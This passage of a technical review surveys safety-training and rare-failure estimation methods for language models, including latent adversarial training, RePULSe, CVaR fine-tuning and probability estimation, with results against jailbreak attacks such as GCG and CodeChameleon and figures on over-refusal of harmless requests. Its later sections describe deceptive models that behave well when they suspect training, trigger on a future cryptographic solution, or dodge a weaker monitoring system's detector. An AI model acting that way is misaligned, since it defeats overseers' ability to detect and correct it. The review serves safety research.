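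LATPC's advantage over ReFAT in over-refusal is uncertain. Its rate of 26.2% is only four requests below ReFAT's 29.2%. In another comparison, Yi and colleagues report 36.2% for LATPC on the same model, which would be worse than ReFAT's rate.

*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) likewise warns that LAT can severely reduce usefulness, and adds that LAT needs 150,000 or more training examples. The paper proposes training on abstract personality traits instead of specific harms, and reports comparable robustness from a thousandth of the data. Some forms of LAT may need less data, though, since Yi and colleagues trained LATPC on about 10,000 requests.

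### Searching for many kinds of failure at once

Targeted LAT repeatedly looks for a change that produces one fixed harmful answer. Real jailbreaks can lead a model to comply in other ways, such as through role-play, code or another language. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* tries to cover more of these by searching for $K$ different changes together.

Each change $v_k$ is a direction that the method adds to an early layer. The method measures the resulting shift in a later layer and averages it over a batch of harmful requests to get $c_k$. It then chooses the directions that maximize the nuclear norm of the matrix of these shifts:

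$$\max_{v_1, \dots, v_K} \big\|[c_1, \dots, c_K]\big\|_*, \qquad \|v_k\| = 1.$$

The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how far its columns extend in independent directions. For two shifts of length 1, the nuclear norm is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles. The search therefore favors changes that strongly affect all the requests but differ from one another. It needs no example of a harmful answer, because the model normally refuses these requests and a large enough shift tends to make the model do something else.

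Training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests under every change in the set and to keep answering harmless ones as it did before. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first four rows show an average harmfulness score out of 100. CodeChameleon disguises a request using code and encryption. DAT is the method from Hu and colleagues that generates extra training prompts.

| Test | No added training | Targeted LAT | ReFAT | DAT | Target-free LAT |
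|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 49.9 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| TAP | 34.3 | 17.7 | 15.1 | 12.7 | 11.6 |
| Translated requests | 15.8 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| CodeChameleon | 23.3 | 19.9 | 18.9 | 19.4 | 6.3 |
| Harmless borderline requests refused | 5.6% | 21.5% | 16.7% | 15.4% | 12.5% |

The older methods generalized well to translated requests but barely helped with coded ones. Target-free LAT cut CodeChameleon's score by about three quarters on Qwen and by roughly two thirds on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The Qwen and Llama models trained with it also refused fewer harmless requests than those trained with the other methods, but the Mistral model did not.

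Some of the directions the search found made models reply with code, which probably explains much of the gain against CodeChameleon. The search found a related failure without access to the attack, as LAT's supporters had hoped. But on Llama-3-8B, target-free LAT did slightly worse than targeted LAT against an attack that puts several examples in the prompt, scoring 7.5 compared with 6.8 (lower is better).

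An ablation on Qwen supports the emphasis on variety. Fine-tuning on refusals without any internal attack reached the lowest training loss but left the model much more vulnerable. One targeted direction helped somewhat, and the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as all 512, so adding more directions stops helping once the set is varied enough. But the experiment has no group trained on 64 similar directions, so it can't fully separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of using more directions.

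The search still covers a limited number of straight-line changes around the activations that known requests produce. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* describes this as a basic limitation of LAT, including its own version. Its seven test attacks also leave out long conversations with people, where the earlier LAT model failed most often.

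## Can a language model be trained on the estimated probability of rare bad outputs?

Researchers have trained small language models this way, but only when some model could still produce examples of the bad output. RePULSe, a 2025 training method, uses a second model that learns to write bad replies. It made bad replies from the main model rarer than ordinary reinforcement learning did, at a similar average reward. Other researchers try to estimate the probability of a failure without finding any example of it, but so far they have tested this only in simple settings, such as single-token outputs from tiny models. Both approaches depend on which prompts developers choose and on a detector that recognizes bad outputs.

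### Why progress slows as bad replies become rare

When a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ earns reward $r$ in reinforcement learning, the update to the model's parameters is proportional to

$$(r(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward. A bad reply loses probability directly only when the model happens to write it. Otherwise it becomes less likely only as a side effect, when the model learns to avoid similar replies or to prefer other ones.

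A simple case shows how much this slows training. Suppose a model has one bad reply with probability $p$, which depends on a single number $z$ through the logistic function, and the reply earns $\Delta$ less than every other reply. Exact gradient training lowers $z$ at a rate of $\Delta\,p(1-p)$, so

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

When $p$ is small, $1/p$ therefore grows linearly, and reducing $p$ to one in a million takes about 1,000 times as long as reducing it to one in 1,000. If each update lowered $\log p$ directly, $z$ would fall at a nearly constant rate and $p$ would shrink exponentially. Real training also has to work from samples, and at one in a million, only about one in 2,000 batches of 500 replies would contain the bad one.

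### Writing bad replies on purpose

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, designed RePULSe to keep lowering the probability of bad replies directly, even after the main model has almost stopped writing them. Each training step works as follows:

1. Define a target distribution that favors replies with low rewards:
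$$\tau_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,e^{-\beta r(x,y)}.$$
2. Train a separate proposal model, $q$, to write replies like those in the target distribution.
3. Draw several replies from $q$ and weight each by $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,e^{-\beta r(x,y)} / q(y \mid x)$, scaled so that the weights for each prompt add up to 1. The weights correct for differences between the proposal and the target.
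4. Draw replies from the main model, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.
5. Move the main model's parameters in the direction
$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \tau_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The term before the minus sign raises the average reward, and the term after it makes bad replies less likely. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance, and values between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked best.

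Suppose a bad reply has a probability of one in a million and a reward 4 points below ordinary replies. With $\beta = 5$, the target distribution multiplies the bad reply's relative weight by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so the bad reply makes up 99.8% of the target. Training keeps pushing the reply's probability down strongly until it gets close to one in 485 million.

The main model would be a poor source of these replies because it is learning to avoid them. Zhao and colleagues train the proposal with a loss that heavily penalizes missing any kind of reply in the target distribution, because a proposal that kept writing the same insult would leave the main model's other failures uncorrected.

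The objective itself is less new than the sampling. The expectation over $\tau_\theta$ is exactly the gradient of $\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[e^{-\beta r}]$, so for each prompt RePULSe minimizes

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r] + \alpha \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[e^{-\beta r}\big].$$

If the loss is $-r$, this is the average loss plus a multiple of the tilted loss from the work on image classifiers. Random samples rarely include the cases that dominate a strongly tilted loss, but a good proposal model can supply them.

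Zhao and colleagues also tried the usual reward-based update on the bad replies, but it backfired. The least terrible reply in a terrible set looks good by comparison, so the model learned to write replies that were bad but not the worst.

### Tests on small models

A toy experiment compared RePULSe with standard reinforcement learning on DistilGPT2, a small language model, using a single prompt, "This man is a", and replies of at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward. A reply counted as bad if it contained a token from a short list made up mostly of swear words. There were few enough possible replies to calculate the total probability of a bad one exactly. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

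By then, the model's typical replies included "member member" and "contributor contributor", because nothing in this experiment penalized drifting away from normal English. When Zhao and colleagues added a strong penalty for drifting, the replies stayed varied. RePULSe still gave a lower probability of bad replies than a version of reinforcement learning that punished low rewards more harshly, at a similar average return (the reward minus the penalty).

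They also trained two larger models on 20,000 prompts, a mixture of harmful and ordinary requests. A separate reward model scored the replies.

| | SmolLM-135M | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 135 million | 1 billion |
| Longest reply | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| A reply counts as bad below | −5 | −7 |
| Test replies per trained model | 50,000 | 10,000 |
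| Training runs per method and setting | 10 | 5 |

On both models, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average return and the probability of a bad reply than the other methods, although on the smaller model it did so only where bad replies were already rare. RePULSe needs samples from two models, so the researchers let the other methods make twice as many updates to the main model.

These tests cover moderately rare failures. In a related comparison, Zhao and colleagues looked at the worst 0.01% of replies from the smaller model and the worst 0.3% from the larger one. They chose these percentages to match the reward cutoffs. At a rate of 0.01%, 50,000 test replies contain only five bad ones, so the experiment can't show whether RePULSe reaches a rate of one in a million.

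The advantage also depends on training for long enough. When the researchers weakened the penalty for drifting, the models took longer to settle, and RePULSe did worse than standard methods that had made twice as many updates. They expect RePULSe to do better than those methods with enough computation, but haven't tested this. They also warn that a model that starts out well behaved may give the proposal too little to learn from. That would be a serious problem for models whose remaining failures are rarest. The proposal is also a model trained to be harmful, so a developer using RePULSe with a capable model would have to keep the proposal from leaking.

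Zhao and colleagues also tested RePULSe against GCG, the automated search for triggers. They ran GCG on ten held-out harmful prompts, drew 1,000 replies to each attacked prompt, and counted an attack as successful if any reply was bad. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate. Its training hadn't used GCG, so this is some evidence that lowering the probability of bad replies can protect against a novel attack.

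But this is weak evidence, because with ten prompts, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate of about 26%. The counting method also favors training that makes bad replies rarer. If an attacked prompt produces a bad reply one time in 1,000, the attack has a 63% chance of counting as a success. At one time in 10,000, the chance falls to about 10%. RePULSe could therefore score better without making a reliable trigger harder to find.

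### Fine-tuning on the worst fraction of replies

A simpler way to concentrate on bad replies is to train on the worst ones in each batch. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) does this with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a worst fraction $\rho$ of cases. Training starts with whole batches so that the model learns what a good reply looks like. It then gradually discards the replies with the highest returns, until only the lowest fraction $\rho$ contributes to the update.

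In the experiments, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, had to continue film reviews in a positive tone and continue online comments without being toxic. The table shows average scores on the most negative or toxic prompts. Higher scores are better.

| Task and model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Training on the worst fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
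| Other toxic prompts, GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The gains on the toxicity tasks are large compared with the variation between the three training runs. The gain on film reviews with GPT-2 is less certain because those runs varied much more. The GPT-J result comes from one run. The models trained on the worst fraction also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive text.

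Chaudhary and colleagues pick the lowest returns from a batch that mixes many prompts, so they mostly select difficult prompts, whereas RePULSe looks for unlikely bad replies to every prompt. In one comparison, they also tried values of $\rho$ from 0.4 down to 0.2, so even the smallest selection was a fifth of the batch, which is not a rare event. The smaller value gave a higher reward but less fluent text.

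Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, apply CVaR to the replies to each prompt separately and train one model for a whole range of $\rho$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho(G(x, y; \rho))\big], \qquad y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, \rho).$$

Here $G$ is the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. A user can ask for more caution when seeking medical advice than when writing a story. The single model nearly matched models trained separately for each level of risk. Feeding $\rho$ into the model's parameters controlled its behavior more reliably than describing the desired caution in the prompt.

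Both CVaR methods draw their replies from the model they are training, so they have the same difficulty as ordinary reinforcement learning. If a bad reply never appears in a batch, selecting the worst replies can't find it.

### Lowering a probability without finding an example

RePULSe still needs a model that can write the bad reply. The Alignment Research Center proposed in 2024 to do without examples altogether, because adversarial training can miss catastrophic inputs in three ways:

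1. Users may try inputs that nobody considered during training.
2. Attackers may spend more resources on the search than the developers did.
3. A capable model may deliberately behave well when it suspects that it is in training.

Some language models have already voiced suspicion that they were being tested.

Suppose a model intends to cause harm but hides this whenever it thinks it is in training. Even if it is extremely good at recognizing training, it will probably mistake training for deployment once in a while. A well-meaning model would almost never produce a complicated catastrophic plan by accident. The center argues that a rough estimate of the probability of such a plan could therefore distinguish the two models, even if the hidden failure is too rare for any search to find.

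We might be able to estimate the probability of something we have never observed. For example, a detector might flag an action only if 20 internal quantities are all too large at once. If each is too large 1% of the time, independently of the others, the probability of a flag is $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$. No feasible amount of sampling would find such an action, but we can easily measure each 1% probability and multiply them.

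The center's simplest version for a whole network treats the model and the detector as one large network and works through it layer by layer:

1. Describe the inputs by a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$.
2. Calculate the mean and covariance that the next layer's activations would have.
3. Treat those activations as Gaussian too, and repeat until the last layer.
4. Read off the estimated probability, $\hat P$, that the detector flags the output.

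Developers could then look for the most dangerous distribution of inputs and train against it:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\mu,\,\Sigma} \; \hat P_{x \sim N(\mu,\Sigma)}\big[C(M_\theta(x)) = 1\big].$$

This combines the two objectives by training the model to make failures rare under the worst distribution the search can find, rather than under a fixed one.

The center considers the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed, though, partly because it doesn't keep track of how the network computed each value. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes the same function again and checks that the two answers agree. They always agree, but an estimate that treats them as independent coin flips gives agreement a probability of one half.

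The other problem is choosing which combinations of activations to include in the estimate. Including combinations that no input could produce may predict failures that can never happen, but an estimate limited to combinations that real inputs produce can't sensibly account for a hidden bad input. Suppose a function has a 50% chance of containing one bad input among $N$, and nobody can feasibly tell whether it does. A reasonable estimate of the failure probability is $1/(2N)$, but an estimate based only on real inputs has to be zero unless it puts some weight on the bad one, which amounts to finding it.

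The center also acknowledged that its methods had not beaten importance sampling, which does search for examples. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes failures more common, then corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[x \in B_\theta] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \in B_\theta]\right].$$

If a bad input is 1,000 times as likely under $q$ as under $D$, each appearance counts for a thousandth.

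### Which estimates are accurate?

Wu and Hilton compared both approaches on transformers with one, two and four layers. They chose eight distributions of random prompts, such as strings of English words or pieces of computer code, and asked how often a particular rare token would be the model's top choice for the next token. They measured these frequencies with about 4.3 billion samples per distribution and selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

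Two of the methods use importance sampling. One adjusts the probability of each prompt token separately, and the other takes a random walk through whole prompts. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them in every possible way. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, without searching for a prompt that produces the rare token. A simple baseline fits a bell curve to the gap between the rare token's score and the highest score.

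Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, which beat the bell curve. Wu and Hilton remain more interested in methods like QLD, because training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate means finding bad inputs and training on them, which is adversarial training. A method that doesn't search for bad inputs could in principle catch failures that no search can find. For instance, if a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but it's easy to estimate the probability of that hash as about $2^{-256}$.

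The ranking depends partly on how we score mistakes. If $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ the estimate, Wu and Hilton's loss is

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. The researchers therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities, which a developer measuring a real model wouldn't have.

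Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace this with a loss that stays finite at zero:

$$\int_p^{\hat p} \frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^k}\,dt.$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite, and $k$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. With $k = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, this is Wu and Hilton's loss. With $k = 1.5$, an estimate ten times too low has about the same loss as one ten times too high.

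They also introduced an estimator called GA-AMLS. It uses the splitting method that Webb and colleagues had applied to images, but moves through the model's activations instead of its inputs. With $k = 1.5$, GA-AMLS beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With $k = 2$, QLD did better than GA-AMLS because QLD tends to overestimate, which this loss penalizes lightly. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

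GA-AMLS's advantage came mostly from the rarest tokens, where the reference answers are also least reliable. A token with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion samples.

For an audit, Parulekar and Liu suggest choosing the estimator according to whether missed failures or false alarms are worse. Training is harder because it changes the model in whatever way lowers the estimate, including ways that make the estimate too low without making failures rarer. An estimator that is accurate on a fixed model could therefore become inaccurate once developers train against it. These comparisons didn't test for this because they used only fixed models.

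The Alignment Research Center has since made progress on a simpler problem. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied basic networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Like the 2024 proposal, their method passes a description of the activations from layer to layer, but it can also include cumulants, numbers that describe how a distribution differs from a bell curve. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it was sometimes over 100 times as efficient as random sampling, and its advantage grew as events became rarer. Wu and colleagues also trained one network to imitate another using only these estimates, without running any examples.

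This shows that training on a calculated average can work, but the result is still far from applying to a language model. The method was compared only with plain random sampling, so these results don't overturn the earlier finding that importance sampling did better. The theory also assumes random weights, and the center's own 2024 proposal points out that treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate of its chance of catastrophe.

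### Estimating the risk in sampled replies

Importance sampling already works fairly well for full replies from chat models. Angell and colleagues (ICML 2026) use it to estimate the chance that a given prompt produces a harmful reply. They shift a model's activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful replies more often, draw replies from it, and weight each by how likely the original model was to write it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. With 500 replies, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary replies would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one.

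The estimates were very sensitive to wording. Another language model reworded each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to get around any safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Estimates below about one in 10,000 are hard to check against 10,000 ordinary samples, but the researchers confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful replies after fewer tries. A developer who trained down the probability for the original wording would therefore have little assurance about the rewordings.

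Angell and colleagues could still predict the highest risk among many prompts. If $F(t)$ is the share of prompts whose risk is at most $t$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $t$ is $1 - F(t)^n$. They estimated $F$ from 30% of the reworded prompts and predicted the results for the rest quite accurately. Because they split the prompts at random, most requests probably had wordings in both groups, so the test provides little evidence about new requests.

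They used the unsafe model only for measurement, but RePULSe needs a similar model. Shifting activations might help with Zhao and colleagues' worry about well-behaved models, because the proposal wouldn't have to find harmful replies by trial and error.

### The estimate depends on the distribution and the detector

A low failure probability under $D$ limits the failure probability elsewhere only if the new distribution isn't too different. Suppose no input is more than $k$ times as likely in deployment as it is under $D$. Then

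$$\Pr_{\text{deployment}}[x \in B_\theta] \;\le\; k \Pr_{x \sim D}[x \in B_\theta].$$

If $k$ is 100, a failure rate of one in a million becomes at most one in 10,000. But an attacker can send the same bad prompt every time. If $D$ draws 20 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, each prompt has a probability of about $10^{-94}$. To rule out every bad prompt, we would have to show that the failure probability is below $10^{-94}$. Sampling can't establish a number that small. A calculation like the one that gave $10^{-40}$ might, but only if its independence assumptions held to extraordinary accuracy.

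The Alignment Research Center suggests more realistic distributions, such as training prompts with added noise, or the inputs that a team of human and AI attackers tends to produce. Developers would estimate the team's small chance of success and train the model to lower it, without waiting for the team to succeed. This still leaves out inputs that the team could never produce. For example, a deceptive model might misbehave only when its input contains the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it predicts someone will solve later. To cover such cases, the center hopes to build into the estimate any information the model has about its future inputs, but how to do this is an unsolved problem.

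The detector's errors are a problem even with ordinary prompts. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply one time in a million, and the detector wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. About 99% of the flagged replies are then false alarms, and training to reduce the estimate would mostly make the model avoid harmless text. RePULSe has a mild form of this problem because, on ordinary prompts, its proposal tended to produce nonsense, which also gets a low reward. Zhao and colleagues used strict cutoffs to exclude nonsense when they measured bad replies, and accepted that they would miss some bad ones.

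For catastrophic actions, the center's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system check the stronger one. The weaker system would have more time, could question the stronger one and run experiments, and would flag anything it didn't understand. Even if it catches only a small share of catastrophic actions, the estimated probability of catastrophe can still distinguish a deceptive system from a well-meaning one. But if the stronger system can identify catastrophic actions that the checker can never recognize, the estimate could be close to zero while the real probability is high.

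The center hasn't made detectors a priority because it thinks it is more likely to fail at finding good estimation methods than at defining a catastrophe well enough to be worth estimating. That seems reasonable for measuring a model that hasn't been trained against the detector. It is riskier for training, because a model can lower its estimated probability of catastrophe by replacing harm the detector recognizes with harm the detector misses.
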